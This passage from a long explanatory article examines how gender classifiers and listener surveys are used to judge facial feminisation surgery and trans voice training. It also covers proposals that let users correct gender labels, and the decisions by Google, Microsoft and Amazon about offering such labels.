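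Both teams also reported an average femininity score, which is easy to misread. In the Yale study it rose from 0.04 to 0.39. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, each of the 13 patients labelled "female" before surgery would have scored at least 0.5, so the average for all 27 could not have been below 0.24. The scale must therefore be different, probably running from −1 for a confident "male" to 1 for a confident "female". An average of 0.04 would then mean that the "male" and "female" results almost cancelled out. The rise from 0.27 to 0.87 that Chen and colleagues reported fits such a scale too, so 0.27 probably does not mean a 27 percent chance of being seen as a woman.

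### What strangers saw

Much of the team behind the 2020 classifier study also surveyed the public. In *Facial Feminization Surgery Changes Perception of Patient Gender*, Fisher, Lu and colleagues (2020) asked 802 people online to label photographs "male" or "female" and rate each face from −10 (masculine) to +10 (feminine). The table compares their results with those of the two classifier studies.

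| Who or what judged the pictures | Labelled "female" before surgery | Labelled "female" after surgery | Cisgender women labelled "female" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four neural networks (Chen and colleagues) | 53% | 98% | 98% |
| Amazon's classifier (Alper and colleagues) | 48% | 74% | Not reported |
| 802 members of the public (Fisher and colleagues) | 57% | 94% | 99% |

When the public judged the patients before surgery, the patients had already tried easier methods such as hormones, makeup and feminine hairstyles. After surgery, their average rating rose from 1.41 to 7.78, which closed about 85 percent of the gap to the cisgender women's 8.93. Ratings improved significantly for 95 percent of the patients.

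People identified the patients as women slightly less often than the four networks did. They still took the patients for men in 5.7 percent of their answers, compared with 0.6 percent for cisgender women. A woman who meets dozens of strangers a day would notice that difference. But a survey photograph is a poor substitute for meeting someone, and respondents may study a face more closely than a passer-by would.

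A smaller study, *Social Perception of Facial Feminization Surgery Outcomes* (Martin, Morrison and colleagues, 2021), also found a difference. It tracked the eye movements of 32 viewers, 14 of them transgender, looking at five women who had had the surgery and five cisgender women who had not. The viewers rated the feminised faces as more masculine than the cisgender women's faces. Transgender viewers looked longer at the forehead, jaw and chin, but their ratings of gender were distributed much like the other viewers' ratings. Ten faces are too few to estimate the usual size of the difference, but the result shows how a graded rating can pick up a difference that a choice between two labels hides.

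The close match between the networks and the public is also a match between averages. If software and strangers each labelled five of ten patients "female", their percentages would be identical even if they had picked entirely different patients. No published study seems to have checked whether the women a classifier labels "male" are the same ones strangers take for men. A patient would need that comparison to rely on her own score.

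### What patients reported

The FACE-Q is a questionnaire on which patients rate their satisfaction with their face, scored from 0 to 100. In *Quantifying Facial Feminization Surgery's Impact*, Alper, Almeida and colleagues (2023) collected answers from 48 patients, some before surgery, some after it and 20 at both times. Average satisfaction with the face overall rose from 35.9 to 66.9, and among the 20 who answered twice it rose from 33.5 to 66.8. Scores for psychological and physical quality of life also improved. The score for social relationships hardly changed, which is surprising if the main benefit is that other people treat the patient as a woman. Most of the 20 gave their second answers about seven months after the operation, so their social lives may not have had time to change.

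Assessments by the software, the public and the patients therefore all show an improvement, but the two studies that address whether they show it in the same people disagree. In their classifier study, Alper and colleagues found no significant correlation between an improved label and satisfaction. In *Facial Feminization Surgery*, a 2023 conference abstract, Choe, Bregman and colleagues concluded that the labels from four networks and 917 members of the public "positively correlated with patient satisfaction".

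Neither study settles whether classifier labels track patient satisfaction. The Yale group had only 27 patients, and at that size a correlation has to reach about 0.38 to count as significant, so a modest link could easily have gone unnoticed. Nearly half of the patients were also labelled "female" before surgery, so their label could not improve however pleased they were, which would weaken any correlation. Choe and colleagues had 303 patients, but their abstract gives no correlation coefficient. It reports high rates of "female" labels and a high average FACE-Q score of 75.1, which doesn't show that the same patients did well on both.

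Amazon's classifier also estimates age, and at Yale it estimated that patients looked 2.4 years younger after surgery, relative to their true age. The effect was greatest in older patients, but younger patients were more satisfied in the questionnaire study, where satisfaction scores were about one point lower for each additional year of age.

Jaw surgery offers a looser parallel. *Assessment of Perceived Facial Age Changes Following Orthognathic Surgery Using Artificial Intelligence* (Elverişli, Alan and colleagues, 2026) found that software's estimate of patients' ages did not change after surgery, while the patients reported less anxiety about their appearance. However, they reported their earlier anxiety from memory, and people who have had surgery may remember the time before it as worse than it was.

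Satisfaction is also an imperfect measure of the surgeon's work. Patients who had waited less than six months for their operation scored 22 points higher than the rest in the Yale questionnaire study. A hospital with a short waiting list could therefore score higher than one with better surgeons. This is a fair reason to keep some outside measure alongside the questionnaire.

### Changes that surgery did not cause

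A label can change for reasons other than the operation. Makeup alone can raise a "female" score, and so can hair or softer light. Standardised photographs control for the angle and, if the clinic is careful, the lighting. Hair is harder to control for because lowering the hairline is often part of the surgery, as it was for 35 of the 48 patients in the questionnaire study. Cropping out the hair would therefore hide some of what the surgeon did, but leaving it in would mean counting the effect of a new haircut as an effect of the surgery.

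Another problem is that months or years may separate the two pictures, and in that time a patient may stay on hormones, grow her hair and get better at makeup. None of the before-and-after comparisons included transgender women who were photographed twice without having surgery in between. Clinics could recruit them from their waiting lists, since a quarter of the patients in the questionnaire study had waited more than two years. If the classifier's labels for these women also drifted towards "female", researchers could subtract that drift from the change measured in surgical patients. Drift can't explain all of the jump from 53 to 98 percent, but it could explain a larger share of the smaller change at Yale.

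The cisgender comparison pictures establish only that the networks worked on cisgender faces, which presumably made up most of their training data, so they don't solve the problem of transfer error. A face after surgery may combine a feminine forehead with broad cheekbones in a way that is rare in such data. The classifier could misjudge that face in either direction, and only human judgements of the same faces could reveal which.

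### Choosing procedures by score

Surgeons also want to know which procedures matter most, since each one adds time, cost and risk. Barnett and colleagues suggested that classifiers and public surveys could help answer this. Choe and colleagues tried this by comparing 12 procedures or regions of the face. The rates were highest for patients who had everything done, with 98 percent of the networks' labels and 97 percent of the public's correct. For surgery on the area where the forehead meets the nose, the rates were 96 and 95 percent. For the other regions, the networks' rates ranged from 68 to 86 percent.

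Surgeons did not assign these procedures at random, though. They presumably operate on the brow when it looks masculine, and Choe and colleagues found that brow surgery gave better results in patients whose features had been more pronounced. The same operation might do much less for a woman with a different face.

*Facial Determinants of Artificial Intelligence-Perceived Gender and Age Following Facial Feminization Surgery* (2025) avoided this problem with edited pictures. The researchers took photographs of 31 transgender women, made versions in which only the upper, middle or lower third of the face showed the effect of surgery, and ran them through Amazon's classifier. Everything else stayed the same, much as in Flying Colors. Femininity scores improved most for the lower third, followed by the upper third. Younger patients gained more from changes to the lower face, and older patients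 from changes to the upper face.

A surgeon who followed Choe and colleagues would start with the brow, and one who followed the 2025 study might start with a young patient's jaw. Patients' satisfaction scores don't show which to treat first, because in the questionnaire study they rose by 38 to 39 points for the jawline, the nose and the forehead. A classifier may also be unreliable on edited faces, because no real person has a face that is one third post-surgery and two thirds pre-surgery.

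Using a score to plan operations makes it less useful for judging them. Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, describes a tool that learns from scans and produces a heat map of the areas a surgeon should concentrate on. The team intends to use the same algorithm after the operation to grade how feminine the result is. Like the recommendations in Flying Colors, the heat map may favour changes that the algorithm overrates, and making those changes would then raise the grade. A separate classifier would provide a fairer grade, and people who had never seen the patient would provide a fairer one still. The hospital also plans to consult patients, which should catch some of these errors.

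### Differences between ethnic groups

Surgeons know that the features that make a face look feminine vary with ancestry. Barnett and colleagues advise allowing for ethnic variation when reshaping a nose, and mention that narrowing the cheekbones helps some Asian patients. Researchers have been slower to account for this variation. *Sex classification of 3D skull images using deep neural networks* (2024) criticises earlier work for relying on "ideal" facial dimensions with too little regard for racial and geographic differences, but its own dataset of 98 skull images is too small to study those differences well.

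If a classifier has learned "female" mainly from white women, it may treat a nose that is ordinary among women of the patient's own background as masculine. It could then label her "male" after a successful operation, as commercial classifiers once labelled many darker-skinned women who had not had surgery. Or the surgeon could raise her score by making her look whiter. Practical Dermatology's *AI Beauty Tools May Favor Narrower Facial Aesthetic Standards* (2026) reports a similar worry that software that rates attractiveness may converge on a narrow and often Westernised type of face.

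The surgical studies are too small to measure either error. Even in the questionnaire study, the larger of the Yale team's two, 31 of the 48 patients were white, leaving 17 from all other groups combined. In *Defining Femininity*, Patel, Glassman and colleagues (2025) asked the public which features look masculine or feminine on faces of various ethnicities, but the faces were computer-generated. A clinic could start by running its classifier on the faces of cisgender women of the same background as each patient, because the patient's own result means little if the classifier mislabels many of those women.

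### Patients who want a different result

Many patients prefer a face that is less feminine than the one a femininity score would rank best. Cronin, Fadich and Lee (2023), in *Assessing Preferences of Facial Appearance in Transgender and Gender Nonbinary Patients*, showed 58 patients several series of five pictures, each running from masculine to feminine features, and asked which they preferred. Trans women mostly chose one of the two most feminine pictures, but a majority picked the most feminine one only for the jaw in profile. Just 18 percent did so for the hairline, and over a quarter preferred a forehead or hairline from the neutral or masculine part of the range.

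The 14 non-binary patients had no common preference, but as a group they avoided features typical of the sex registered at their birth. Of their 55 choices, 53 were neutral or typical of the other sex. Twelve of the 14 had been registered female, so for most of them a higher "female" score would mean that the operation had failed. The five trans men's preferences also varied, although five people can't represent trans men in general. Research on trans men is scarce. Of the 338 studies in *Facial Gender-Confirmation Surgery*, a 2026 mapping review, 78 percent concerned feminisation and only 7 percent dealt with patients' preferences.

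Newer questionnaires cover more than appearance. In *Patient satisfaction following gender affirming facial surgery*, Hosseini, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 86 patients with the GENDER-Q, which also covers social and psychological results, and with a second questionnaire on gender dysphoria. Both questionnaires can record a benefit to a patient even if the classifier's label for them never changes.

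Cronin and colleagues' pictures could also be used to measure success. Of the 51 patients who answered the question, 40 said that picture series like these, or an app that simulated the operation, would be very or extremely useful for planning. A surgeon could keep the pictures a patient chose before the operation, then ask the patient and strangers how closely the result matched them. By this measure, an operation that left a non-binary patient's face as androgynous as they had hoped would count as a success.

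## Voice scores calibrated for transgender speakers

Studies of facial feminisation surgery compared software's judgements with the public's only on average. For voices, the French team of Doukhan, Devauchelle and colleagues made the comparison speaker by speaker in *Voice Passing* (2024). They ran classifiers that had learned only "female" and "male" on transgender women's voices, then converted the scores into estimates of how many listeners would hear a woman. These estimates matched listeners' answers far better than pitch did. But nobody has shown that practising with such a score changes how a person sounds to others.

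### What pitch leaves out

Testosterone lowers a trans man's voice, but oestrogen does not raise a trans woman's voice after puberty, so she needs training or surgery to change it. *TruVox Web-Based Software for Vocal Pitch Training in Transgender Women* (Weese, Wilkens and colleagues, 2025) reports that training usually takes 15 to 25 sessions, often at more than $100 an hour in the United States. Many people therefore practise alone with an app.

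Most of these apps measure pitch, which is easy to calculate and understand. But listeners also respond to resonance, which depends on the size and shape of the throat and mouth, and to a lesser extent to rhythm, intonation and choice of words. Someone who reaches the pitch an app recommends can therefore still be called "sir" on the telephone, and a very high pitch may simply be falsetto.

### Forty-one speakers and 57 listeners

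Doukhan and colleagues recorded 41 people reading the same short fable in French. Eight were cisgender men, 12 were cisgender women and 21 were transgender women who had had voice therapy but no voice surgery. They were between 20 and 69 years old.

The team then played the recordings online to 57 French speakers, who answered "female", "male" or "I don't know". The listeners did not know that some speakers were transgender. They also had to guess each speaker's age, which was there to distract them from the question about gender. The answers gave each voice a rating:

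Voice femininity percentage = 100 × ("female" answers + ½ × "I don't know" answers) / all answers

Listeners almost never disagreed about the cisgender speakers. For the trans women, 47.6 percent of answers were "female", 47.4 percent "male" and 5.0 percent "I don't know". Ratings for individual trans women ranged from near 0 to near 100. Listeners hesitated longest over the voices they disagreed about.

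A high rating doesn't guarantee that strangers take the speaker for a cisgender woman, because a listener who thinks "that's a trans woman" may well answer "female". A rating of 50 can mean either that half the listeners heard a woman and half heard a man, or that nobody could tell. A non-binary speaker might want the second result and be unhappy with the first. Reporting the "I don't know" answers separately would distinguish the two results.

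### From a binary classifier to a predicted rating

The software first removes the non-speech parts of the recording. It then splits the rest into overlapping windows of about 1.5 seconds, classifies each as female or male, and averages the results. The classifiers were trained on outside recordings of celebrities on YouTube, speakers on French television and volunteers reading sentences aloud, with equal numbers of women and men.

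The last step is to calibrate this average, the raw score. The team used isotonic regression, which fits a curve as closely as possible to the listeners' ratings without letting it fall as the raw score rises. Here is an invented example with five speakers.

| Speaker | Raw score | Listeners' rating | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 5% | 5% |
| B | 0.70 | 30% | 25% |
| C | 0.80 | 20% | 25% |
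| D | 0.90 | 60% | 60% |
| E | 0.98 | 95% | 95% |

A new speaker with a raw score of 0.9 would get a prediction of 60 percent, because listeners gave that rating to the earlier speaker with the same score. C has a higher raw score than B but a lower rating. The curve can't go down, so the method gives both the average of their ratings, 25 percent.

As a result, a speaker who practises with the score sees no change when improving from 0.70 to 0.80, but gains 35 points when improving from 0.80 to 0.90. That jump depends heavily on speaker D. With 57 listeners, the rating of a voice that divides them evenly has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and that error carries over into everyone else's prediction. More speakers would make the curve smoother and more reliable.

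Calibrating with a rising curve also keeps voices in the order the classifier ranked them. If the classifier scores one woman above another and listeners do the opposite, the calibrated scores will still disagree with the listeners. Calibration can help only if the classifier already ranks voices roughly as people do.

This design needs few rated voices, which are expensive to collect. The classifiers learned from thousands of unrated speakers, and listeners were needed only for the last step. In *An investigation of regression-based prediction of the femininity or masculinity in speech*, Liebig, Wagner and colleagues (2022) predicted perceived femininity or masculinity more directly, using recordings of 86 German speakers, 17 of them transgender.

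### How closely the scores matched the listeners

The next table shows R², the share of the variation in listeners' ratings that each method accounted for, where 1 is a perfect match. Every method went through the same calibration.

| Basis of the prediction | Cisgender speakers | Transgender women |
|---|---|---|
| Vocal tract length | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Pitch | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Pitch and vocal tract length | 0.94 | 0.53 |
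| The team's older classifier | 0.985 | 0.79 |
| Best new classifier | 0.999 | 0.94 |

Among trans women, pitch and vocal tract length together failed to explain almost half the variation, presumably because voice training can change one feature of a voice without changing the others. The two measurements would have looked excellent in a test of only cisgender speakers.

If the trans women's ratings had a standard deviation of 35 points, which is plausible for ratings spread between 0 and 100, the typical error would be about 25 points for pitch and about 8 for the best classifier. A woman deciding whether to keep practising could learn little from a prediction of 60 if her rating might really be 85, but she could learn a good deal from one that is usually within 8 points.

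The 0.94 is probably too high, though. Doukhan and colleagues fitted the calibration curve to the same 41 speakers they used to report the results, and they describe no test on speakers left out of the fitting. In the invented table, too, the calibrated scores match three of the five speakers perfectly, but that doesn't show how well they would match a sixth. The team also trained about 1,700 models and reported the ones that did best on these speakers. Neither problem is likely to explain the whole lead over pitch. Vocal tract length was fitted with the same flexible curve and still reached only 0.06. The team also tried the strongest design with five sets of training data, and the best classifier from each set scored above 0.91. The team could get a fairer figure from its existing recordings by leaving out one speaker at a time, as Asgarian and colleagues did with their dementia patients.

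The classifier that best predicted listeners' judgments of the trans women's voices, with an R² of 0.94, was 94.2 percent accurate at telling women from men in broadcast recordings. The most accurate classifier scored 98.1 percent on those recordings but had an R² of 0.92 for the trans women. With 21 trans women, that difference in R² could easily be chance. Still, a developer who picks a classifier by its advertised accuracy cannot be sure of getting the one that suits transgender users best.

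Doukhan and colleagues attribute the best model's success to its training on volunteers reading aloud, as the 41 speakers also did. They suspect that other models may do better on spontaneous speech, which they did not test. Users care mostly about conversation, and someone who can maintain a voice while reading a rehearsed paragraph may lose it in an argument.

### Older speakers and trans men

The software was less accurate for older speakers. The team tested this on a separate collection of French radio and television speech, where the task was to label speakers female or male. The classifier that best predicted listeners' ratings was correct for 96.2 percent of speakers aged 20 to 35 and 90.3 percent of those over 65. The most accurate classifier was correct for 99.3 percent of the younger group and 96.0 percent of the older group.

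Among the over-65s, both classifiers made more mistakes on women than on men. This fits the tendency of pitch to fall with age in women and rise in men. An older trans woman might therefore get a score that is too low. But the age test compared labels with the speakers' recorded gender, not with what listeners heard. If strangers also mistake some older women for men on the telephone, part of the drop in score correctly predicts what listeners would hear. The 41 rated speakers, whose average age was 39, are too few for a separate calibration curve for older people.

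The study included no trans men, and testosterone does not necessarily solve the problem for them. One participant on testosterone in *Gender-Affirming Voice Training Delivered by a Novel Mobile App* (Alter, Kruglik and colleagues, 2026) described "a particular sound to a trans guy kind of voice" that makes people pause. A pitch tracker would miss this, and so might a score that counts only whether listeners answer "man". A new speech corpus, *TMASC* (2026), concentrates on transmasculine speakers and might supply voices for a similar listening test.

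Only part of the French system is publicly available for now. The team added its best binary classifiers to a free program but said it needed to talk to regulators before distributing the calibration, because others could use it to pick out people with unusual voices. That concern is reasonable, but without the calibration, users get only raw scores like the 0.9, which have the same weakness as the uncalibrated makeup score in Flying Colors.

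### Whose goal the software serves

Even when a score predicts how listeners will classify a voice, the speaker must still decide how to be heard. Alex Ahmed, who studied voice-training software for a doctorate at Northeastern University, worked with other transgender people on an app that would leave that choice to the user. VICE's *When You've Transitioned but Your Voice Hasn't Caught Up* reports that one participant in Ahmed's research had put off transitioning because she felt she had to meet "the perfect female binary, including voice" from the start. Existing apps typically offered only masculine or feminine goals, while Ahmed's would accept a goal anywhere between or outside them.

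The result was Project Spectra (2020), an Android app with four exercises, pitch feedback and customisable goals. About 20 people worked on it for a year and a half, according to The Pitt News' *New app helps trans people with voice training and gender confirmation*, and Ahmed said their first aim was for users to feel that the app respected their choices. The same principle guides the design of the voice display in Ahmed and Borkin (2020), *Data Visualization for Transgender Voice Training*. Ahmed objected to more than the number of options in other apps. A talk summary, University of Pittsburgh's *Alex Ahmed, PhD*, says that these apps may help some trans people but also reinforce the idea that clinical and technical knowledge is the main way to understand one's own gender.

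A calibrated score is open to that criticism, since the judgments of 57 strangers set the scale. Doukhan and colleagues partly answer it by reporting a percentage instead of a verdict, so that a user can aim for 30 or 70 as well as 100. Some people do want the strangers' view. One of Alter and colleagues' interviewees wished for someone with "an outside perspective on how I'm being read", and a score could serve that person well. It could be useless to another, who is non-binary and did not want a coach explaining how to speak like a man. A third wanted a low-pitched feminine voice and could find only lessons that began with an exaggeratedly feminine one.

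Letting users set the goal creates a problem because many don't have one yet. Povinelli, Zhu and Zhao (2025), in *Beyond the “Industry Standard”*, interviewed six voice experts and ten transgender people who had trained their voices, and concluded that existing technology fails to define clear goals. The makers of TruVox, a free web program from the University of Cincinnati, had played down which pitches count as feminine for fear of discouraging people. Several testers liked that the program did not "gender" their pitch, as a rival app does with pink and blue zones. But others asked to be told what a feminine pitch was, and one asked, "how do I know what pitch to go for?"

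An app could reconcile these wishes by offering the information and letting the user decide whether to look. It could play several voices, show how listeners rated each one, and ask the user which they like. The user would then choose their own goal, informed by the listeners' ratings.

### What the trials measured

No published trial shows that an app's feedback changed how listeners perceive its users' gender or improved users' wellbeing. The French score has not been tested in any such trial. When Doukhan and colleagues published it, they were still building an interface to find out whether the score met users' expectations.

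The aim is realistic, because training with a human teacher seems to work, although the evidence is weak. The review *Speech therapy for transgender women* describes gains in pitch, in how feminine listeners find the voice and in voice-related quality of life. It also reports small samples and a lack of randomised trials and control groups. An app that achieved even some of these gains would help people who can't get or afford a therapist.

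The largest quantitative test of an app so far is the TruVox study by Weese and colleagues. In a single session, 21 transfeminine people repeated seven exercises ten times each, trying to match a target pitch on a moving graph. Their average error fell in all seven exercises, significantly in six. When they read a sentence at 200 hertz, for example, it fell from 26.8 hertz in the first five attempts to 20.8 in the last five. This shows that people get better at the exercises within an hour or so, but not whether their ordinary speech changes. The researchers did not measure perceived femininity, which they thought one session could hardly affect.

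Participants in the session were pleased when their error fell and disappointed when it rose, and some asked to see the researchers' notes. One got so close to the target on her first attempt that she complained she could only get worse. In an earlier remote test, another user wrote that one exercise at its default settings "feels like I'm failing". A falling error can keep someone practising, but a target they can't reach may make them stop, and the default of 200 hertz was the same for everybody.

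A longer test of TruVox started in June 2025 and ended early, in July, with six people enrolled. According to the trial-listing site Syfrah (2025), trans women were to have four weekly online sessions with a therapist and practise with TruVox for about half an hour a day in between. The trial team has since published the data as *Terminated clinical trial of TruVox* (2026). With six people and no comparison group, the trial could not have shown whether the software made a difference, and its registered outcomes did not include listeners' judgements.

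Alter and colleagues tested Attuned, a free app from Weill Cornell Medicine and Ithaca College that combines video lessons with a pitch tracker. Eighteen transgender and non-binary people used it for a week in 2025. All of them liked it overall. A few thought their voices had begun to change, but most hadn't noticed a change yet. Their main complaint was that they couldn't tell from the app whether they were doing the exercises correctly. The interviewers were from the team that developed the app, so participants may have been kinder about it, and Alter and colleagues say the results are not evidence that the app works.

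People had been asking for that kind of feedback for years. In the University of Cincinnati's *How do I sound?* (2022), Vesna Novak, who later led the TruVox project, compared learning from videos to doing yoga with nobody to correct your pose, and imagined an app that tells users they are "5% better today". A pitch tracker can easily produce such a number, but it may not match how strangers hear the voice.

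Even a well-calibrated score could become inaccurate once people practise to raise it, just as a search for makeup can settle on looks the classifier scores too highly. The 41 French speakers had not been trying to raise their scores. Someone who does so for months could also strain her voice without the score showing it. A trial should therefore play recordings from before and after training to new listeners, and compare people who practised with the score with people who used only a pitch graph.

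Researchers planned to start the next trial in December 2026, comparing Attuned with in-person training in 50 people over 11 weeks (Syfrah, 2023). Participants will fill in two questionnaires about their voices, so the trial may show whether they feel better about how they sound. But the researchers will not assign people to the two groups at random, so those who choose the app may already differ from those who choose in-person training. The listed outcomes again include no judgments by listeners. The team will record every participant at the beginning, in week 4 and in week 11 to measure pitch and resonance, and could also play the recordings to strangers.

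## Letting users correct the gender label, or removing it

Makeup and voice scores show users how a classifier rates them. In 2025, Quaresmini and Zanotti proposed that users instead tell the system which label is right, and that their answer be final. Some companies have stopped offering gender labels. Both changes can spare people a wrong label, but neither is much use to someone who wants to know how strangers see them.

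Quaresmini and Zanotti took their idea from conversation. People often misgender one another, or treat someone as the wrong gender. In a Canadian survey they cite, 59 percent of non-binary respondents and 25 percent of transgender men and women said this happened to them every day. But someone who calls a woman "sir" can apologise and get it right the next time, whereas most gender classifiers give her no way to object.

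### Five seconds to object

The proposed software predicts a gender from the user's photograph and displays it. It then gives the user five seconds to type "man", "woman" or "non-binary" if the prediction is wrong, or to leave the field blank if it is right. The system adopts whichever of the three words the user types, and treats a blank field as confirmation of its prediction.

Read literally, the published algorithm would return the predicted label if users typed anything it doesn't recognize, including "agender", "none of your business" and even "nonbinary" without the hyphen. A programmer could easily make it accept the unhyphenated spelling, and Quaresmini and Zanotti say that developers can add more labels. The larger problem is that users cannot decline a label, and the paper sets aside the people who would want to.

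Quaresmini and Zanotti give no reason for choosing five seconds. Five seconds may be enough for someone who expects the question and has a keyboard, but it is short for someone who uses a screen reader, reads the language slowly, or is upset by the label. Someone with a colleague looking over their shoulder may also prefer not to answer rather than come out. The researchers have built a prototype for internal evaluation but report no test with users, so it is unclear how many people would answer in time.

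A longer deadline would help, but it would not answer the simplest objection to the design, that a company could just ask people their gender. Suppose 1,000 people use the system, the three labels suit all of them, and the classifier is wrong about 50, of whom 20 miss the deadline. The table compares the proposal with two alternatives.

| Design | Must answer to get the right label | See a wrong guess | Keep a wrong label |
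|---|---|---|---|
| Ask everyone, with no classifier | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess, and treat silence as agreement | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Guess, and make everyone confirm | 1,000 | 50 | 0 |

The classifier saves effort only if the company treats no response as agreement, but this leaves 20 people with the wrong label. If everyone has to confirm their label, the classifier no longer saves effort and still shows 50 people a wrong guess. The photograph also becomes unnecessary, because everyone is giving their gender themselves.

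Quaresmini and Zanotti largely accept this objection. They concede that their method takes longer, makes the system less automatic and would realistically work only on devices such as smartphones, but they think respecting users justifies the loss of efficiency. That is a good answer to a company that insists on using a classifier, but it gives a company without one no reason to adopt it.

### Learning from corrections

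One practical reason to keep the classifier, according to Quaresmini and Zanotti, is that users could agree to let the system learn from their photographs and answers. The developers would check its accuracy at fixed intervals, such as once a year, and update it when it had become accurate enough. It would at first be unable to recognise non-binary people, because its original training data has only two labels.

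According to the paper, accuracy on non-binary users should improve as their answers accumulate. This is hard to reconcile with its argument that gender cannot be read from a face. Corrections can give the system the right label for Robin, the non-binary gym member in the earlier example, but they can't help it label a stranger who looks like Robin but is a woman.

If the 20 people who missed the deadline had agreed to share their data, the system would also store its own mistakes as answers from users. Developers could avoid this by training only on labels that people had typed or actively confirmed.

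Quaresmini and Zanotti also propose a formula for how useful a classifier remains over time:

U(t) ∝ A(t) / L(t)

U is usefulness, A is accuracy, and L is how incomplete the list of labels has become as people adopt new terms for gender. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If accuracy rose from 0.90 to 0.95 while incompleteness doubled from 0.10 to 0.20, usefulness would fall by almost half. The formula reflects the sensible point that a classifier can become more accurate on its existing labels while those labels suit fewer people. But the paper gives no way to measure incompleteness, and a complete list of labels would make usefulness infinite. The paper presents the formula as a hypothesis for others to test.

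Learning from users also shifts work onto the people the classifier serves worst. Genderify, a service that guessed gender from names, faced ridicule in 2020 for its results. A spokesperson replied that the company had "very much relied on the feedback of transgender and non-binary visitors" to improve the service, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Quaresmini and Zanotti raise this problem themselves and plan to study whether it is unjust to make marginalised people do the correcting.

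### Lying for an advantage

If the user's answer is final, a man can type "woman" to get a benefit meant for women. Quaresmini and Zanotti give the examples of a reserved parking space and a discounted ticket from a vending machine on International Women's Day. They reply that nobody should use a gender classifier to decide who gets a service or an advantage. Under that rule, the man would gain nothing by lying, and the machine could not deny a transgender woman her discount.

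The rule would have prohibited Giggle's automatic check, which the paper discusses. Operators could still run women-only apps, but they couldn't use a classifier to decide who can join. They would need another method, and men could lie if the app asked users to declare their own gender. Sall Grover used a classifier because large numbers of men were trying to join. The rule therefore protects women whom the software would wrongly refuse, but doesn't solve the problem of keeping men out.

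The paper's example of an acceptable use is an online clothes shop that sends customers straight to the men's or women's section. A transgender woman whom the software labels "man" could correct the label before the page loads. A mistake there does little harm, but the shop could easily offer a menu with two buttons instead. The rule tends to restrict classifiers to tasks that hardly need them.

What counts as an advantage is also unclear. If a website shows an advertisement for a well-paid job only to users it has labelled "man", those users gain something, although nobody has formally refused the others. An operator following the rule would have to decide whether it allows personalised advertising at all.

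### Why a correction is not feedback

When a transgender woman types "woman", the system repeats her answer back to her. She may find that respectful, and it may spare her a wrong form of address, but she already knew her gender. She learns only what the software predicted, which it displays first. This is a crude form of score feedback, without a number showing how sure the software was.

Quaresmini and Zanotti recognise that correction has limits for people who care about passing. For a trans man who wants others to see him as a man, a wrong first guess reminds him that they may not, and a later apology doesn't change that.

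Retraining on corrections could make the classifier worse at predicting what strangers see. Suppose strangers see people with a certain kind of face as men, but most users with such faces correct the label to "woman". Training on their corrections would make the classifier more likely to label those faces "woman", which would improve its guesses about how people identify but worsen its guesses about how strangers see them. A company that wanted to offer both kinds of prediction would need two classifiers, one trained on users' own answers and the other on strangers' judgements.

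### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

In February 2020, Google's image-tagging service for developers, Cloud Vision, stopped tagging people as "man" or "woman" and began returning a label without a gender. Google's explanation, quoted in Biometric Update's *Google responds to limitations of gender labels in facial analysis*, was that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance". This is a good reason to stop claiming to detect gender identity, but it doesn't rule out a label that openly describes appearance, such as Clarifai's "gender appearance".

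The decision put pressure on other vendors to follow. But the researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock thought it did not go far enough and said every label a system puts on a human being should be "opt-in, consensual, and revokable", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Microsoft, IBM, and Amazon are under pressure to drop gender labels* (2020). The correction algorithm does not meet that standard, because it labels users before asking them.

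Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would retire its gender classifier, along with software that estimated age and emotion or detected smiles, hair and makeup. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023. Its stated reason, which differed from Google's, was that customers could use such predictions to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

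By then, accuracy was no longer the main objection to Microsoft's classifier. Qiu and colleagues tested a version from after the *Gender Shades* repairs, and it mislabelled only about 4 percent of darker-skinned women. Microsoft still withdrew the classifier. A classifier that works well on everyone can still help someone discriminate, and may do so more efficiently than an inaccurate one.

Microsoft made an exception for what it called "controlled accessibility scenarios", such as Seeing AI, its app that describes the surroundings to blind people. The exception is easy to defend, since a sighted person gets the same impression at a glance. But transgender people who used Microsoft's classifier on their own faces were due to lose it. If consent were the test, they would have had at least as good a claim to an exception, because they had chosen to be classified and the strangers whom Seeing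 AI describes have not.

Amazon still sells gender labels and relies on advice to prevent misuse. In its documentation, it warns developers against using the label for decisions that affect access to services, which is close to Quaresmini and Zanotti's rule. But the people in the photographs may never hear of this advice, and a developer who ignores it still gets a label and a score.

### How Ada Ada Ada kept Microsoft's classifier

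Microsoft did not fully retire its classifier. The artist Ada Ada Ada was still running weekly pictures of her transition through it and found that it worked after the company had said it would be gone. 404 Media's Emanuel Maiberg reported this in *Microsoft Provided Gender Detection AI on Accident*. Microsoft told him that an error had left a "very small number" of users with access, and it cut them off after he asked about it.

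This was a minor lapse, and nothing suggests that it harmed anyone, but it shows how hard it is for outsiders to verify that a company has withdrawn a feature. Microsoft learned about the error from a journalist, who had the story because an artist happened to be logging the results every week.

The end of access also stopped Ada Ada Ada's weekly comparison of Microsoft's labels with those of four other classifiers. Face++, the Chinese one, had disagreed with the rest most often. She suspected that the software, like gender, depends on the culture it comes from. Her results can't rule out another explanation, which is that the companies set their thresholds differently.

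Her project also involves a gender judgement that no vendor can withdraw. 404 Media notes that under Instagram's rule against female nipples, whether a picture counts as nudity often depends on the gender the person appears to be. She never sees a gender label and can only infer one when Instagram removes a picture.

The removals became more frequent later in her transition, but they did not follow a clear pattern. The first picture removed showed her pouting and squeezing her breasts together, which a moderator may have found sexual. Instagram later removed one of her holding up a novel, but left up one of her wearing nipple clamps. A user in her position cannot correct the platform's assumption about her gender, because the platform has not told her what it assumed. The surest way to remove that judgement would be to apply the same nudity rule to everyone.

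### Asking a chat model

General chat models can do some of what the withdrawn classifiers did. Google's image-tagging service stopped returning "man" and "woman" in 2020, but the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash named people's gender in Elobaid's 2026 test and was usually right. This didn't require building a gender classifier, because a model that learns to describe pictures in ordinary language also learns to use phrases like "a woman in a red coat".

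The 2026 audits described earlier give users reasons for caution. Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal did well on one collection of videos but no better than chance on another, and MMaDA-MixCoT's accuracy on women depended heavily on how tightly Atabuzzaman and Thomas cropped the pictures. Someone who tested a selfie on such a model might get a different answer just by trimming the edges.

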